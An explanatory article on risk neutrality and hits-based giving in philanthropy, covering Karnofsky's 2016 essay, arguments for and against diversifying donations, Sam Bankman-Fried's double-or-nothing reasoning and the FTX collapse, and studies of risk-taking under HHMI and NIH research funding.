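# Risk neutrality and hits-based giving in philanthropic research funding

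## What do hits-based giving and risk neutrality mean?

Hits-based giving is an approach to grantmaking in which a funder accepts that most projects may fail, because a few very large successes (the "hits") can do enough good to make up for the failures. Holden Karnofsky set out the approach in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the American grantmaker he then led. Its task was to give away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

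Hits-based giving rests on risk neutrality, the view that someone trying to do good should rank options only by the expected amount of good, regardless of how widely the possible results vary. By itself, this rule favours no particular kind of grant. Hits-based giving adds the factual claim that the options that rank highest are often long shots. A risk-neutral funder who doubted this claim would be willing to spend everything on well-proven charities.

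### Two grants with the same expected value

Karnofsky explained the rule with two imaginary grants of $1 million each. The first is certain to prevent exactly 500 premature deaths. The second has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

- Sure grant: 1 × 500 = 500 deaths prevented
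- Long shot: (0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 5,000) = 500 deaths prevented

Open Philanthropy would regard the two grants as equally promising. The word "expected" is slightly misleading here, because the second grant cannot prevent exactly 500 deaths. That figure is the average number of deaths each such grant would prevent if a funder made a great many of them.

The two grants differ in their spread, which is how far the possible outcomes lie from the average. Spread is usually measured by the standard deviation, which is zero for the sure grant and 1,500 deaths for the long shot, three times its expected value. "Risk" in the technical sense also refers to spread. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Risk aversion* defines a riskier option as one whose possible outcomes differ more widely in value. In everyday speech a risk is a chance of something bad, but neither grant in the example can do any harm.

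A risk-neutral funder is indifferent between the two grants. A risk-averse funder prefers the sure one, and would still prefer it if it prevented somewhat fewer deaths. If that funder would choose a grant certain to prevent 400 deaths over the long shot, they would be giving up 100 expected lives for certainty. A risk-seeking funder prefers the long shot, and would still prefer it if its expected number of deaths prevented were somewhat lower.

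Diversifying means dividing a budget among several grants instead of spending it all on the one with the highest expected value. Suppose a funder has $10 million and ten long shots of the kind described, which succeed or fail independently, and that a project given ten times the money would do ten times the good. Giving all the money to one project has a 10% chance of preventing 50,000 deaths and a 90% chance of preventing none. Giving $1 million to each of the ten leaves the expected value at 5,000 deaths prevented, but cuts the chance of total failure from 90% to about 35% and the standard deviation from 15,000 to about 4,700. The split is therefore better for a risk-averse funder but makes no difference to a risk-neutral one.

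The same arithmetic means that a risk-averse funder with a large enough budget can also practise hits-based giving, because the overall result can be fairly predictable even if most grants fail. A hundred independent long shots would yield ten hits on average, and the chance of getting none would be less than one in 30,000.

### Why a donor might prefer the sure grant

Donors who choose the safer option may do so for quite different reasons, and the phrase "risk aversion" covers at least three of them.

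The most familiar kind of risk aversion concerns money. *What Is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2017) defines risk aversion with respect to a particular good, and its first example is a person who prefers a certain $50 to an even chance of $0 or $100. Economists traditionally explain this by diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each extra dollar adds less to a person's well-being than the one before. If, for illustration, the benefit of a payout grew with its square root, $50 would be worth about 7.1 units and the gamble only 5 on average, the same as a certain $25. Such caution is sensible when a person's own living standard is at stake. As the essayist Brian Tomasik puts it, securing one's basic needs matters more than a long-shot bet for a second mansion.

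Little of this carries over to giving. Tomasik observes that sparing ten animals from suffering is ten times as good as sparing one, even if the donor's satisfaction does not grow in proportion. The five-thousandth person saved by the long shot has as much to gain as the first. Yet an article on Giving Compass, a website for donors, reports that donors often think they should be as risk-averse in their philanthropy as in their personal investments, and calls this a mistake. Some risk aversion is still justified, because charitable spending can also have diminishing returns once the best projects have the money they need. Effective Altruism Concepts accepts this but holds that these returns fall much more slowly than the value of money to an individual, so altruists should be close to risk-neutral about money. How close they should be is an empirical question that depends on the field and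 the size of the funder.

A second possibility is that the donor is averse to risk in the amount of good itself. Stefánsson and Bradley distinguish this from the first attitude with an example from the philosopher Bengt Hansson. A professional gambler owns one copy of a book he is fond of and turns down an even chance of ending up with either no copy or three. The gamble would leave him with one and a half copies on average, so a decision analyst concludes that he must be risk-averse. The gambler replies that his trade has made him neutral about risk, and that he refused because a second and third copy would be of almost no use to him. Another owner might refuse the same offer for an entirely different reason, because he dislikes gambling.

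In Karnofsky's example, a donor can't justify caution the way a gambler can, because every death prevented counts the same. A donor who prefers preventing 500 deaths for certain must therefore be giving weight to the spread of possible outcomes itself. Whether this can be rational is disputed, and facts about charities wouldn't settle the question. The standard theory of rational choice rules out such a preference when outcomes are measured by what the chooser ultimately values, but the philosopher Lara Buchak has defended it.

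Finally, a donor may not want to be seen to fail. Lewars (2026), in *Most donors get risk wrong*, advises large donors, many of whom hold their wealth in the stock of a single company but give only to the organisations with the most evidence behind them. These donors made their money by taking risks, so they are used to variance. Lewars explains their caution by arguing that a failed grant is more embarrassing than a failed investment and harder to explain to a spouse, a co-founder or the friend who recommended the charity. Schieber (2026), in *Failure as a KPI*, describes the same reluctance among institutional funders, who feel great pressure to be good stewards of the money and seldom discuss what did not work. She proposes that they report the percentage of their initiatives that fail, since a funder with no failures has probably been avoiding risk.

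Embarrassment is unpleasant for the donor but has no bearing on how much good the grant does in expectation. It can make the results worse, because a donor who dreads admitting a mistake will keep funding a project that has already failed, as Lewars says many do. Embarrassment also influences his advice on portfolios. He calculates that five grants, each with a 4% chance of a big hit, have an 82% chance of producing none, and concludes that anyone making so few grants cannot claim a high tolerance for risk. A risk-neutral donor could accept those odds. The better reason to worry about them is that, as Lewars says elsewhere in the piece, most donors who took such risks would quit after a year.

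### Karnofsky's 2016 essay

Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy was open to funding work more than 90% likely to fail, provided the overall expected value was high enough. He claimed no basic preference for risky grants over safe ones, and thought his organisation was unusual among funders in having no strong view either way. He also conceded that expected value is often impossible to estimate precisely, so the concept illustrates the aim more than it provides a working formula. He suspected, however, that much of the best philanthropy is a "hits business", and gave three reasons.

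Karnofsky's first argument for hits-based giving is historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research into more productive crops for poor countries. This led to the Green Revolution, which is credited with saving more than a billion people from starvation, a figure Karnofsky took from Wikipedia. According to one biographer, the feminist philanthropist Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of the crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. In the United States, conservative donors spent heavily on long-range efforts to change the legal profession, though they had no way to predict whether these would succeed. Karnofsky chose these cases for the size of their effects and left open whether each effect was good. He argued that a portfolio with one of these successes and many failures would still have done very well per dollar.

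He saw the objection that nobody writes histories of failed gambles. He answered in a footnote that the examples do not come from a huge field, since the list of the most prominent philanthropists interested in any one of these issues would have been fairly short. Two years later, in a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin published as *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he called the case studies cherry-picked but said they had still moved him because the successes were so much larger than he had expected. The case studies show that hits of this size can happen, but not how often a funder who looks for them will find one.

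The second reason is comparative advantage. Philanthropists have less money than governments or private investors, but they need not make a profit or justify each decision to a wide audience. They can therefore pay for new and unproven ideas, work that may take decades, and repeated failures before a success. If other institutions are badly placed to fund these things, good opportunities of this kind are more likely to remain unfunded.

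For the third, Karnofsky turned to venture capital, where investors put money into many young companies and earn most of their return from a handful. By Lewars's figures, roughly two-thirds of venture financings return less than the sum invested, and only about 4% return more than ten times that sum. A philanthropist likewise has a fixed sum to allocate among projects with widely varying outcomes, and Karnofsky thought philanthropy was even better suited to hits than investing because it doesn't have to make a profit. His argument is weakened, though, by the fact that venture investors can tell how a company is doing from its price and drop the losers quickly. Without careful monitoring, a donor has no such signal and may pay for failures for much longer.

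Karnofsky's most contentious conclusion from these reasons was that a funder seeking hits has to give up several rules that work well elsewhere, including at GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded to find programmes backed by strong evidence. His test was whether a rule would have excluded the biggest successes imaginable. Requiring strong evidence fails this test, because good evidence takes sustained funding to produce and so tends to exist only where other funders have already been. Requiring a high probability of success fails too. Karnofsky also rejected deferring to experts, although he would have taken it as a bad sign if no expert agreed with him. He was willing to support controversial work, noting that hostility to contraception was part of what had kept governments away from research on the pill.

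Other rules on Karnofsky's list concern how a decision looks from outside. He did not expect to be able to justify every grant fully in writing, and he worried that staff, out of fear of being seen to fail, would avoid a good grant because it would be hard to explain publicly. Open Philanthropy therefore had different people write the public account after the decision. Karnofsky also declined to put extreme weight on avoiding conflicts of interest. Some of the people whose judgement he valued most were his friends and housemates, and he preferred to disclose these ties and seek out opposing views rather than bar their advice.

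All these rules exist to protect funders from their own bad judgement, which is hard to detect when most grants are expected to fail. If every grant has a 10% chance of success, ten in a row will fail about 35% of the time. If the chance is only 2%, ten in a row will fail about 82% of the time. A funder with ten failures would therefore have only weak evidence about which success rate applies to its grants.

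Karnofsky wanted funders to rely on deep knowledge instead of the rules. He thought grants should come from staff who know a field and its people extremely well, with as few others as possible able to dilute the decision, and that the funder should consider a project's best and worst plausible results. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, he said that he and Tuna had to be persuaded of the merits of half of a programme officer's grants, by value. Another 40% needed only to look reasonable to them. The last 10% were approved on the basis of a short email unless someone raised a serious objection within 24 hours.

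### Coefficient Giving's restatement

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) attributed the change of name to its growing work for donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz. The next month Klemin (2025), in *Coefficient Giving Newsletter*, announced a new explanation of the method, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, which keeps Karnofsky's two grants, his three reasons and most of his argument. It adds a fourth reason, that risky ideas are underfunded because they look odd or uncertain. Karnofsky had made that point mainly to argue against demanding evidence. The new explanation also reports failures: grants for gene-drive technology against malaria have advanced the science but not yet saved lives, and after COVID-19 most of the pandemic-preparedness spending that its grantees argued for was never authorised.

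Coefficient Giving now describes its approach more cautiously than it did in 2016. It expects many of its grants to perform about as well as predicted, some to achieve nothing, and a few to account for a disproportionate share of the good. It will not fund a project if it cannot tell what success would look like, and its staff forecast the odds of success and track those forecasts. It also suspects that its models and intuitions are more often optimistic than pessimistic, and notes that failed high-risk bets can have real downsides. It says both can be practical reasons to favour a lower-risk grant even when a riskier one looks better in theory.

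This can be consistent with risk neutrality. Suppose the long shot's chance of success is really 6%, but enthusiasm has led the funder to estimate 10%. Its expected value is then 300 deaths prevented, and the sure grant is better. Or suppose the 10% is correct, but each failure sets back other work and leads to 50 deaths. The expected value falls to (0.1 × 5,000) − (0.9 × 50) = 455, and the sure grant is again better. In neither case has the funder given any weight to the spread of outcomes. A risk-neutral funder that corrects for its own optimism may therefore end up with a rather cautious set of grants, which an outsider could easily mistake for risk aversion.

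Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, described a similar shift in the Stanford Social Innovation Review soon after the organization changed its name. He had once expected the best grants to be either very well proven or very speculative, rather than somewhere in between. He now thinks excellent grants can be found anywhere along that range, including in policy advocacy and global health research.

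AI alignment research, which Coefficient Giving has funded since 2015, seeks to make artificial intelligence systems reliable, safe and in line with human intentions. The question of risk is especially pressing for its funders because much of the work aims to prevent a catastrophe that may never come and, as Berger says of grants against catastrophic risks generally, there is little chance to learn and adjust along the way. Funders must also divide their money among competing approaches to making these systems safe before anyone knows which will succeed.

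## Why would a risk-neutral altruist not diversify?

A risk-neutral funder gives each dollar to the project with the highest marginal value, meaning the expected good that the next dollar would do. Uncertainty about which project will succeed is not by itself a reason to fund several, because moving a dollar to a project with lower marginal value does less good in expectation.

### Landsburg's argument

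In *Giving your all*, an article in the online magazine Slate, the economist Steven Landsburg (1997) advised ordinary donors to give all their donations to one charity. He assumed that recipients matter equally, so that saving a second life is worth as much as saving the first. He also assumed that a household's gift is so small relative to the problem that it barely changes the value of a further gift. If both assumptions hold, the best charity for a donor's first dollar is also the best for the last.

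Landsburg's example was a donor choosing between CARE, which helps starving children, and the American Cancer Society. Someone who sends the first $100 to CARE has judged that CARE will make better use of it. That gift barely changes the number of starving children, so CARE remains the better choice for the next $100. Landsburg did not accept uncertainty about which charity is better as a reason to split the money, because the donor's best guess is the same for the second $100 as for the first.

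Diversifying makes sense elsewhere in life because a single choice can noticeably reduce the problem. Two hours of golf meet much of a person's need for exercise, and one purchase of Microsoft shares can give a small portfolio all the technology stock it needs. But no household can noticeably reduce world hunger. Landsburg added that if a stranger gave $100 to CARE, few donors would conclude that CARE's needs had been met and send their own money elsewhere. Yet a donor who switches charities after giving $100 treats their own gift as if it had met the first charity's needs. He suspected that such donors enjoy being able to say they have helped ten charities.

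The financial journalist Felix Salmon, in *On giving to charity*, objected that Landsburg assumed a fixed giving budget. A person moved by a second appeal may give money they would otherwise have spent on a holiday, in which case the first charity loses nothing. The objection is fair for many households, but it doesn't apply to a foundation that has already decided how much to spend this year.

### The proof for a small donor

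Let V be the expected good that all projects together will do, given the money each of them has. A donor has a small sum, d, and gives d₁ to one project, d₂ to another, and so on. Write m₁, m₂ and so on for the projects' marginal values. For small gifts,

V after the gifts ≈ V before + m₁d₁ + m₂d₂ + … + mₙdₙ

The gifts add up to d, so they increase V by at most d times the largest marginal value. They reach that maximum only if every dollar goes to a project with that marginal value. If one project has a higher marginal value than every other, it should get all the money.

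The proof works even if nobody knows what a grant will achieve, because V is already an average over the possible outcomes. V also does not have to be a straight line, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. For example, a donor may believe that progress against malaria becomes less urgent as malaria becomes rarer.

The approximation leaves out the gift's effect on the marginal values. Suppose the best project does 10 units of good per extra $1 million and the second-best does 8, and that the best project's figure falls by 0.1 with each $1 million it receives. A gift of $10,000 lowers it from 10 to 9.999. The two projects would be level only after $20 million, so even a donor with $15 million should give it all to the best project. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib (2008) that a donor would have to be extremely wealthy and extremely generous to turn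 the world's most important cause into the second most important.

### What spreading buys and what it costs

Suppose that a $1 million grant has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good and otherwise does none, and that grants succeed or fail independently.

| Number of grants | Chance of no hit | Expected good | Expected good per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10 units | 10 units |
| 10 | 35% | 100 units | 10 units |
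| 50 | 0.5% | 500 units | 10 units |

If each grant independently has a 10% chance of being a hit, the chance that fifty grants produce no hits is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But spreading money across more grants doesn't raise the expected good per dollar, so a risk-neutral funder would not pay anything extra for the added safety.

In practice, spreading money for safety usually reduces the expected good, because projects are seldom equally good. Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, points out that splitting a donation lowers its expected value unless the charities do exactly the same expected good per dollar. Suppose a funder has $10 million. The best project could use the whole sum and has a 10% chance of success. If it succeeds, it does 100 units of good per $1 million. Nine other projects are identical except that their chance of success is 8%.

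Spending all $10 million on the best project yields 100 units in expectation, with a 90% chance of nothing. Giving $1 million to each of the ten projects yields 82 units in expectation (10 from the best project and 8 from each of the other nine), with a 42% chance of nothing. If a unit is one life, a funder who diversifies gives up 18 expected lives to make total failure less likely.

The loss depends on how much better the best project is than the others. If the nine others had each had a 9.9% chance, the split would have lost less than one unit. Under Landsburg's rule, every dollar would still go to the best project, but a funder who ignored the rule would do almost no harm. The argument is therefore strongest when some projects are clearly much better than others, and someone who believes in hits should expect such differences.

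### Equal lives, unequal dollars

The same reasoning applies to how altruists earn money. In *Salary or startup?* (2012), an article for 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do good, Carl Shulman argued that a donor can often treat a guaranteed gift of $1,000 as no better than a one-in-ten chance of giving $10,000. His reason was that a tenth vaccine protects another child, while a tenth Ferrari adds little to its owner's life.

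Shulman used figures from the economists Robert Hall and Susan Woodward, who followed thousands of American companies backed by venture capital. The average founding team ended up with a stake worth $9.2 million, though about two-thirds got less than $1 million. The value of such a gamble depends on how fast extra money loses its value to the person who receives it. Economists express this as a coefficient of relative risk aversion, or curvature for short. At a curvature of 0, every dollar is worth as much as the last. At 1, doubling someone's money halves the value of their next dollar, and at 2 it cuts that value to a quarter. Hall and Woodward calculated that people with a curvature of 2 should value the founders' gamble at only $0.9 million. Someone with a curvature of 0 who meant to give the money away would value it at the full $9.2 million.

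Shulman's condition was that the donations not grow large enough to use up the cause's best opportunities. Beyond that point, a funder can be risk-neutral about the good done and still be risk-averse about money.

Tomasik guessed that $1 billion would do at most 300 to 500 times as much good in his hands as $1 million, because he had needed years to find a few excellent charities and would have to find hundreds. On that guess, a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1 billion, which is worth $1 million in expected dollars, would do at most half as much expected good as a certain $1 million. He advises picking one charity when the options are large organisations that can readily expand, but diversifying among small start-up charities, where the value of extra money falls quickly and a funder can learn from trying several.

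### Small donors in a shared market

Even a donor who supplies a thousandth of a cause's money may have to consider that additional money does less good as the cause receives more. Paul Christiano, a researcher who has written on how altruists should invest, at first thought he could be neutral about investment risk because his own savings were too small to affect any cause. He then noticed that most donors hold similar assets, so when the stock market rises and his savings grow, other donors also have more to give and charities need his money less. Tomasik notes that donations to Yale fell by 28% in 2008–09, while the market fell by 38%.

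Tomasik illustrates the effect with a charity that prevents one unit of suffering per dollar until it has $100 million, and 0.9 units per dollar after that. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely, and the charity will have $110 million in a boom and $90 million in a slump. A donor with $1 million is too small to affect either figure. If the donor holds cash, the money prevents 950,000 units on average. If the donor instead makes an investment that doubles in a boom and becomes worthless in a slump, the expected number of dollars is the same, but they arrive only when each does less good, so the average falls to 900,000. A fair coin toss for the same stakes would keep the average at 950,000, because its outcome doesn't depend on the market. A small donor is therefore neutral only about private risks, not about risks that everyone shares.

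Christiano nevertheless concluded that altruists should favour risky investments, because he thought that for most causes the value of extra money falls slowly as funding grows. In 2023 the economist Philip Trammell argued that the case for high financial risk tolerance is weaker than it looks. He assumed that a philanthropist should maximise expected good, and disputed only how much financial risk this justifies.

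Trammell imagines a billionaire whose ideal portfolio is 60% stocks and 40% bonds, and who divides $1 billion equally among 1,000 managers. If 999 of them hold that mix, the last manager should too. Controlling only a thousandth of the money doesn't justify buying only stocks, because her stocks would rise and fall with everyone else's. Small donors to the same cause are in her position. They should work out how much risk the cause's whole pool of money ought to bear, then invest to bring the pool closer to that level.

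Trammell makes an exception for risks peculiar to one donor, such as the chance that a particular start-up will fail, so a small philanthropist can be unusually willing to found a company. But start-ups also tend to rise and fall with the market, often more sharply than established firms. He infers that if some of a cause's supporters have their wealth in start-ups, the others should invest especially cautiously to compensate.

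How much risk the pool should bear depends on its curvature, and there is little evidence on what that is. Open Philanthropy had estimated a curvature of about 0.375 for the kind of global health work that GiveWell recommends, whereas estimates for individuals are typically well above 1. Trammell thought the figure was too low for this purpose because it measures the effect of one funder spending more while everything else stays the same. In a slump, other donors, governments and the poor may also have less to spend, which makes each remaining dollar more valuable. Future donations to a cause are also uncertain and tend to fall when markets do, which gives its current supporters another reason to hold some safe assets.

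One argument for more risk did persuade him. A funder that is free to choose among causes can switch when the best opportunities in one run out, so the value of each extra dollar falls more slowly. Overall, he guessed that philanthropists should take only slightly more investment risk than individuals do with their own savings.

Trammell presented this as a guess with wide uncertainty. A researcher at Open Philanthropy replied that much of what supports the rural poor, such as government spending and subsistence farming, hardly moves with stock markets from year to year. The researcher thought it very unlikely that Trammell's correction could raise the curvature from under 0.4 to above 1. Neither can settle how much investment risk an endowment should take without better estimates for particular causes.

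The dispute matters less for choosing grants. A fall in share prices does not cause a vaccine trial to fail, for example. If a grant's success is independent of how well the rest of the field is doing, a small donor can still judge it by its expected value alone. Trammell's objections apply mainly to inferring risk neutrality about wealth from risk neutrality about good, and that inference can be most harmful when a funder stakes everything.

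### Betting the whole fortune

Suppose a funder can take a bet that has a 51% chance of doubling the stake and a 49% chance of losing it. The bet returns 1.02 times the stake on average, so a funder who values every dollar equally should bet their whole fortune, and do so again after each win.

After ten such bets, the expected fortune is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22, times the original. But the funder loses everything unless they win all ten, which would multiply the fortune by 1,024 and has a probability of 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12% (1 in 840).

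Gamblers often follow a different rule, the Kelly criterion, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Here it would mean staking 2% of the fortune each time. Ten bets would then raise expected wealth by only about 0.4%, but even ten straight losses would leave 82% of the money. The Kelly bettor almost always ends up richer than someone who stakes everything, but staking everything gives higher expected wealth because the rare 1,024-fold win is large enough to outweigh all the losses. A funder who valued every dollar equally would therefore be right to stake everything. Trammell defends this conclusion, as the economist Paul Samuelson did before him, against people who think the Kelly bettor's usual success makes staking everything a mistake even for such a funder.

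Few funders could truthfully say that they do. Suppose the fortune is all the money its cause has and the curvature is 0.375. Doubling the money then multiplies the good it does by about 1.54, so each bet lowers the expected good by 21%, and ten bets lower it by 91%. Even a curvature of 0.03 would make each bet lower the expected good. A rule that looks harmless for a $10,000 donor is therefore ruinous for someone who supplies most of a field's money, even though both care only about expected good.

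Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research, was such a funder. He promised to give away nearly all of his wealth. In a December 2020 Twitter thread, reproduced by Elm Wealth (2022), he considered a bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. He said the Kelly criterion suggests a stake of $10,000 for someone with $100,000, but he would probably bet about $50,000 because his utility was "closer to linear". If his utility had been exactly linear, he would have bet the full $100,000.

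Bankman-Fried went further in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and asked him whether he would keep playing it. Bankman-Fried said he would, provided the two Earths did not interact, since otherwise the second might not double the value. Cowen objected that repeated play would lead to near-certain extinction. He was alluding to the St Petersburg paradox, in which a game has infinite expected value although almost every round pays very little. Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

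Diminishing returns to money are not a reason to refuse Cowen's game, because the prize is a doubling of the Earth itself. A person who is risk-neutral about good therefore has to accept each round, and after ten rounds there is a 99.88% chance that nothing remains. Refusing means rejecting risk neutrality about good, as some philosophers do, or doubting that the offer could be genuine. Diminishing returns do apply to Bankman-Fried's bets on FTX and Alameda, because the winnings would have been dollars.

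Bankman-Fried's critics concentrated on that difference. Matthew Yglesias, in Slow Boring's *Some thoughts on the FTX collapse*, had heard him argue that someone as rich as he was should be indifferent to a 50:50 double-or-nothing bet. When FTX failed in November 2022, Yglesias first thought of a man who did not believe in diminishing returns and had ruined important projects that relied on his money. Aaronson, in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the geometry of conscience*, wrote that Bankman-Fried's estimated net worth fell by about $15 billion, to below zero, within two or three days. Haghani and White (2022), in *A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle*, thought that his near-total lack of risk aversion might explain his choices better than anything else, and said they had never met anyone who made important financial decisions that way.

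The view had supporters before FTX collapsed. In *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, Constantin quotes an exchange from the 80,000 Hours podcast. Robert Wiblin told Bankman-Fried that gambling $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for an individual but "not so crazy" for an altruist, and Bankman-Fried completely agreed. The episode's description also recommended a 10% chance of giving $15 billion over a certain $1 billion. After the collapse, Wiblin (2022) said in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* that the description was meant to convey Bankman-Fried's view. Wiblin himself leaned towards the certain $1 billion because returns diminish at that scale, and diminish faster in small fields.

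Whether he is right depends on how much other donors give. With a curvature of 0.375 and no other money in the field, the gamble produces about 54% as much expected good as the certain gift. If other donors had already put $10 billion into the same field, the gamble would produce about 26% more expected good than the certain gift. Both calculations assume the donor is risk-neutral about the amount of good done.

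Other critics doubted Bankman-Fried's estimates of the odds. The forecaster Nate Silver told Fortune (2024) that Bankman-Fried was "not a very good calculator of odds" and was also willing to gamble everything, a combination Silver called very destructive. In the double-or-nothing example, a funder who believes the chance of winning is 51% when it is really 49% loses 18% of the fortune in expectation over ten bets and faces almost certain ruin.

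The arithmetic of these bets also assumes that the worst outcome is zero and that bettors stake their own money. Neither was true of FTX. Judge Lewis Kaplan, who sentenced Bankman-Fried in March 2024, said that Bankman-Fried knew Alameda was spending customers' money on risky investments, political contributions and property in the Bahamas, and that "the funds were not his to use" (remarks reproduced in Cowen, 2024, *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*). A calculation of expected good should include customers' losses, which would have counted heavily against the gamble.

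A long-shot grant risks only a small part of a foundation's wealth. A foundation that makes fifty $1 million grants stakes a fiftieth of its budget on each, and loses only that money if the grant fails. Even if it spent a whole year's budget on one project that failed, it would still have its endowment and could try again the next year.

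## Does accepting failure produce more large successes?

Hits-based giving depends on the factual claim that funders who accept more failures get more large successes for their money. A foundation that puts a fiftieth of its budget into each long shot can afford to lose most of them, but that does not make long shots good grants. An ideal test of the claim would give similar scientists the same sum for the same number of years, tell a random half of them that failure would not count against them, and count the large successes in each half. Real funding programmes are harder to compare because those that tolerate failure usually also give more money, for longer, to unusually promising scientists.

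### The Howard Hughes investigators

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research in the United States, to pay for three projects. The reviewers liked two of them, which built on his earlier work. They thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH gave him the grant but advised him to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it instead, knowing his funding would probably end if it failed. Four years later the reviewers of his renewal application told him they were glad he had ignored their advice, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

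Capecchi took the risk despite his funder. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) asked whether a funder could get more results like his if scientists had less to lose by taking such risks. In the final version, published in the RAND Journal of Economics in 2011, they compared NIH grantees with scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a wealthy non-profit.

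A standard NIH grant (an R01) pays for a specified project and comes up for renewal after three to five years. HHMI typically appoints a scientist for five years, usually renews the appointment at least once, and lets the scientist change projects freely. If it ends an appointment, it keeps paying for two more years. HHMI still ended 15.5% of appointments after the first term and 28.3% of the remaining ones after the second. A scientist's recent achievements had no clear effect on the first decision but a strong effect on the second.

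The economists compared 73 investigators whom HHMI had appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes. The prizes were worth about a third of a typical R01 grant, so the winners still depended on the NIH. The two groups already differed at the start. For example, HHMI's investigators had raised an average of $1.45 million, compared with $1.10 million for the prize winners.

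To allow for such differences, the economists estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from factors such as career age, past NIH funding and the number of high-impact papers the scientist had led. They dropped 49 people who had no close counterpart in the other group, which left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. They then gave the most weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI investigators, and compared how much each group's output had changed since the appointments.

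| Type of paper | HHMI investigators compared with prize winners |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Most-cited 5% for their year | 55% more |
| Most-cited 1% for their year | 97% more |
| Flops | 35% more |

A flop here is a paper whose citation rank among papers from the same year is lower than that of any paper the scientist published before the appointment. The investigators also moved into newer topics and returned to fewer of their old ones. Their output pulled ahead only after four or five years, so an evaluation at the end of a three-year grant would have missed the difference.

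The increase in flops among HHMI-funded scientists is weaker evidence of risk-taking than it first appears. Azoulay and colleagues emphasize it because scientists who take more risks should have more failures as well as more successes, whereas one might expect fewer bad papers if HHMI had merely picked better scientists. But scientists who write more papers usually write more bad ones too. Flops rose by 35% and all papers by 39%, so the share of papers that flopped hardly changed, while the share in the top 1% rose by about 42%. This calculation is rough because the flop figure comes from a simpler comparison that does not adjust for each scientist's earlier output. It also omits failed experiments that never led to a paper.

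Differences in funding also complicate the comparison. HHMI's research budgets were generous, and its investigators did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH grantees. A risk-neutral funder cares about the number of hits per dollar. If the investigators had twice as much money as the prize winners, 97% more top papers would mean slightly fewer top papers per dollar. Azoulay and colleagues reply that papers per dollar may be a poor measure of productivity if very creative ideas are scarce, since extra money could not then produce many more of them.

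Prestige may also have played a part. According to The Scientist's *The HHMI Bump*, Azoulay and other collaborators found that after scientists joined HHMI, citations to some of their earlier papers jumped. The jump was nearly twice as large for papers in lower-profile journals. Azoulay and colleagues considered the effect too small to explain their main result.

The economists could not rule out that HHMI's judges had picked scientists who were about to do bolder work anyway. A list of the candidates who narrowly missed an appointment would have helped, but they did not have one. Their results are therefore good evidence that HHMI's investigators produced more hits, and weaker evidence that HHMI's package of long terms, freedom, money and detailed feedback was the cause. The results do not separate the effect of tolerating failure from that of the rest of the package. HHMI also chose only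 scientists of exceptional promise, and the economists did not know whether the programme would work as well on a larger scale.

### Why scientists and reviewers avoid risk

Suppose each of 100 laboratories can choose between a safe project, which does one unit of good, and a long shot with a 10% chance of doing 20 units. If they all choose long shots, society can expect 200 units of good instead of 100. But a scientist who needs a success to renew a grant would then have a 90% chance of losing the laboratory. Society can spread its risk over 100 laboratories, while each scientist has only one, so every scientist may sensibly choose the safe project.

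*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) describes several pressures that discourage risky research. Scientists will propose safer work if they believe reviewers punish risk, whether or not the belief is true. Public agencies answer to politicians, who may prefer steady progress to a string of failures with an occasional breakthrough. A failed experiment can also save other researchers time, but the person who ran it gets little of the benefit. In a survey of scientists supported by the Fast Grants programme, 78% said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies did not constrain them.

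A funder often cannot tell an unlucky scientist from an idle one, so it cannot solve the problem by renewing every grant. Manso's earlier mathematical model of this difficulty led to the HHMI study. In the model, the best way to encourage exploration is to tolerate early failure and reward long-term success. Tolerance lets the scientist try something new, and the later reward gives them a reason to work hard. The funder does best if it can promise not to stop paying after a poor start, even if stopping would by then save money. HHMI's lenient first review and stricter second one closely match this approach.

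Funding agencies can be more cautious than their reviewers because of how they combine reviewers' scores. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader point out that agencies typically rank proposals by a simple average, although novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. For example, a proposal with scores of 8, 8 and 8 out of 10 beats one with scores of 10, 10 and 3, but a funder looking for hits might well prefer the second because two of the three reviewers thought it outstanding.

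To see whether risk-taking scientists really do lose out, Azoulay and Greenblatt examined 103,164 funding periods of R01 and equivalent grants between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways, using the papers that each grant produced in its first period. For each measure they compared renewal rates for the riskiest tenth of grants and the least risky tenth, after adjusting for differences between scientists, institutions and grants:

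- Grants with extreme results, whether very good or very bad, had a renewal rate 9.5 percentage points lower, a fall of about a fifth.
- Grants whose results disrupted existing knowledge had a rate 11.1 points lower, a fall of about a quarter.
- Grants on which scientists moved away from their own earlier work had a rate 6.9 points lower.
- Grants on topics far from what others in the field were studying had a rate 4.0 points lower.

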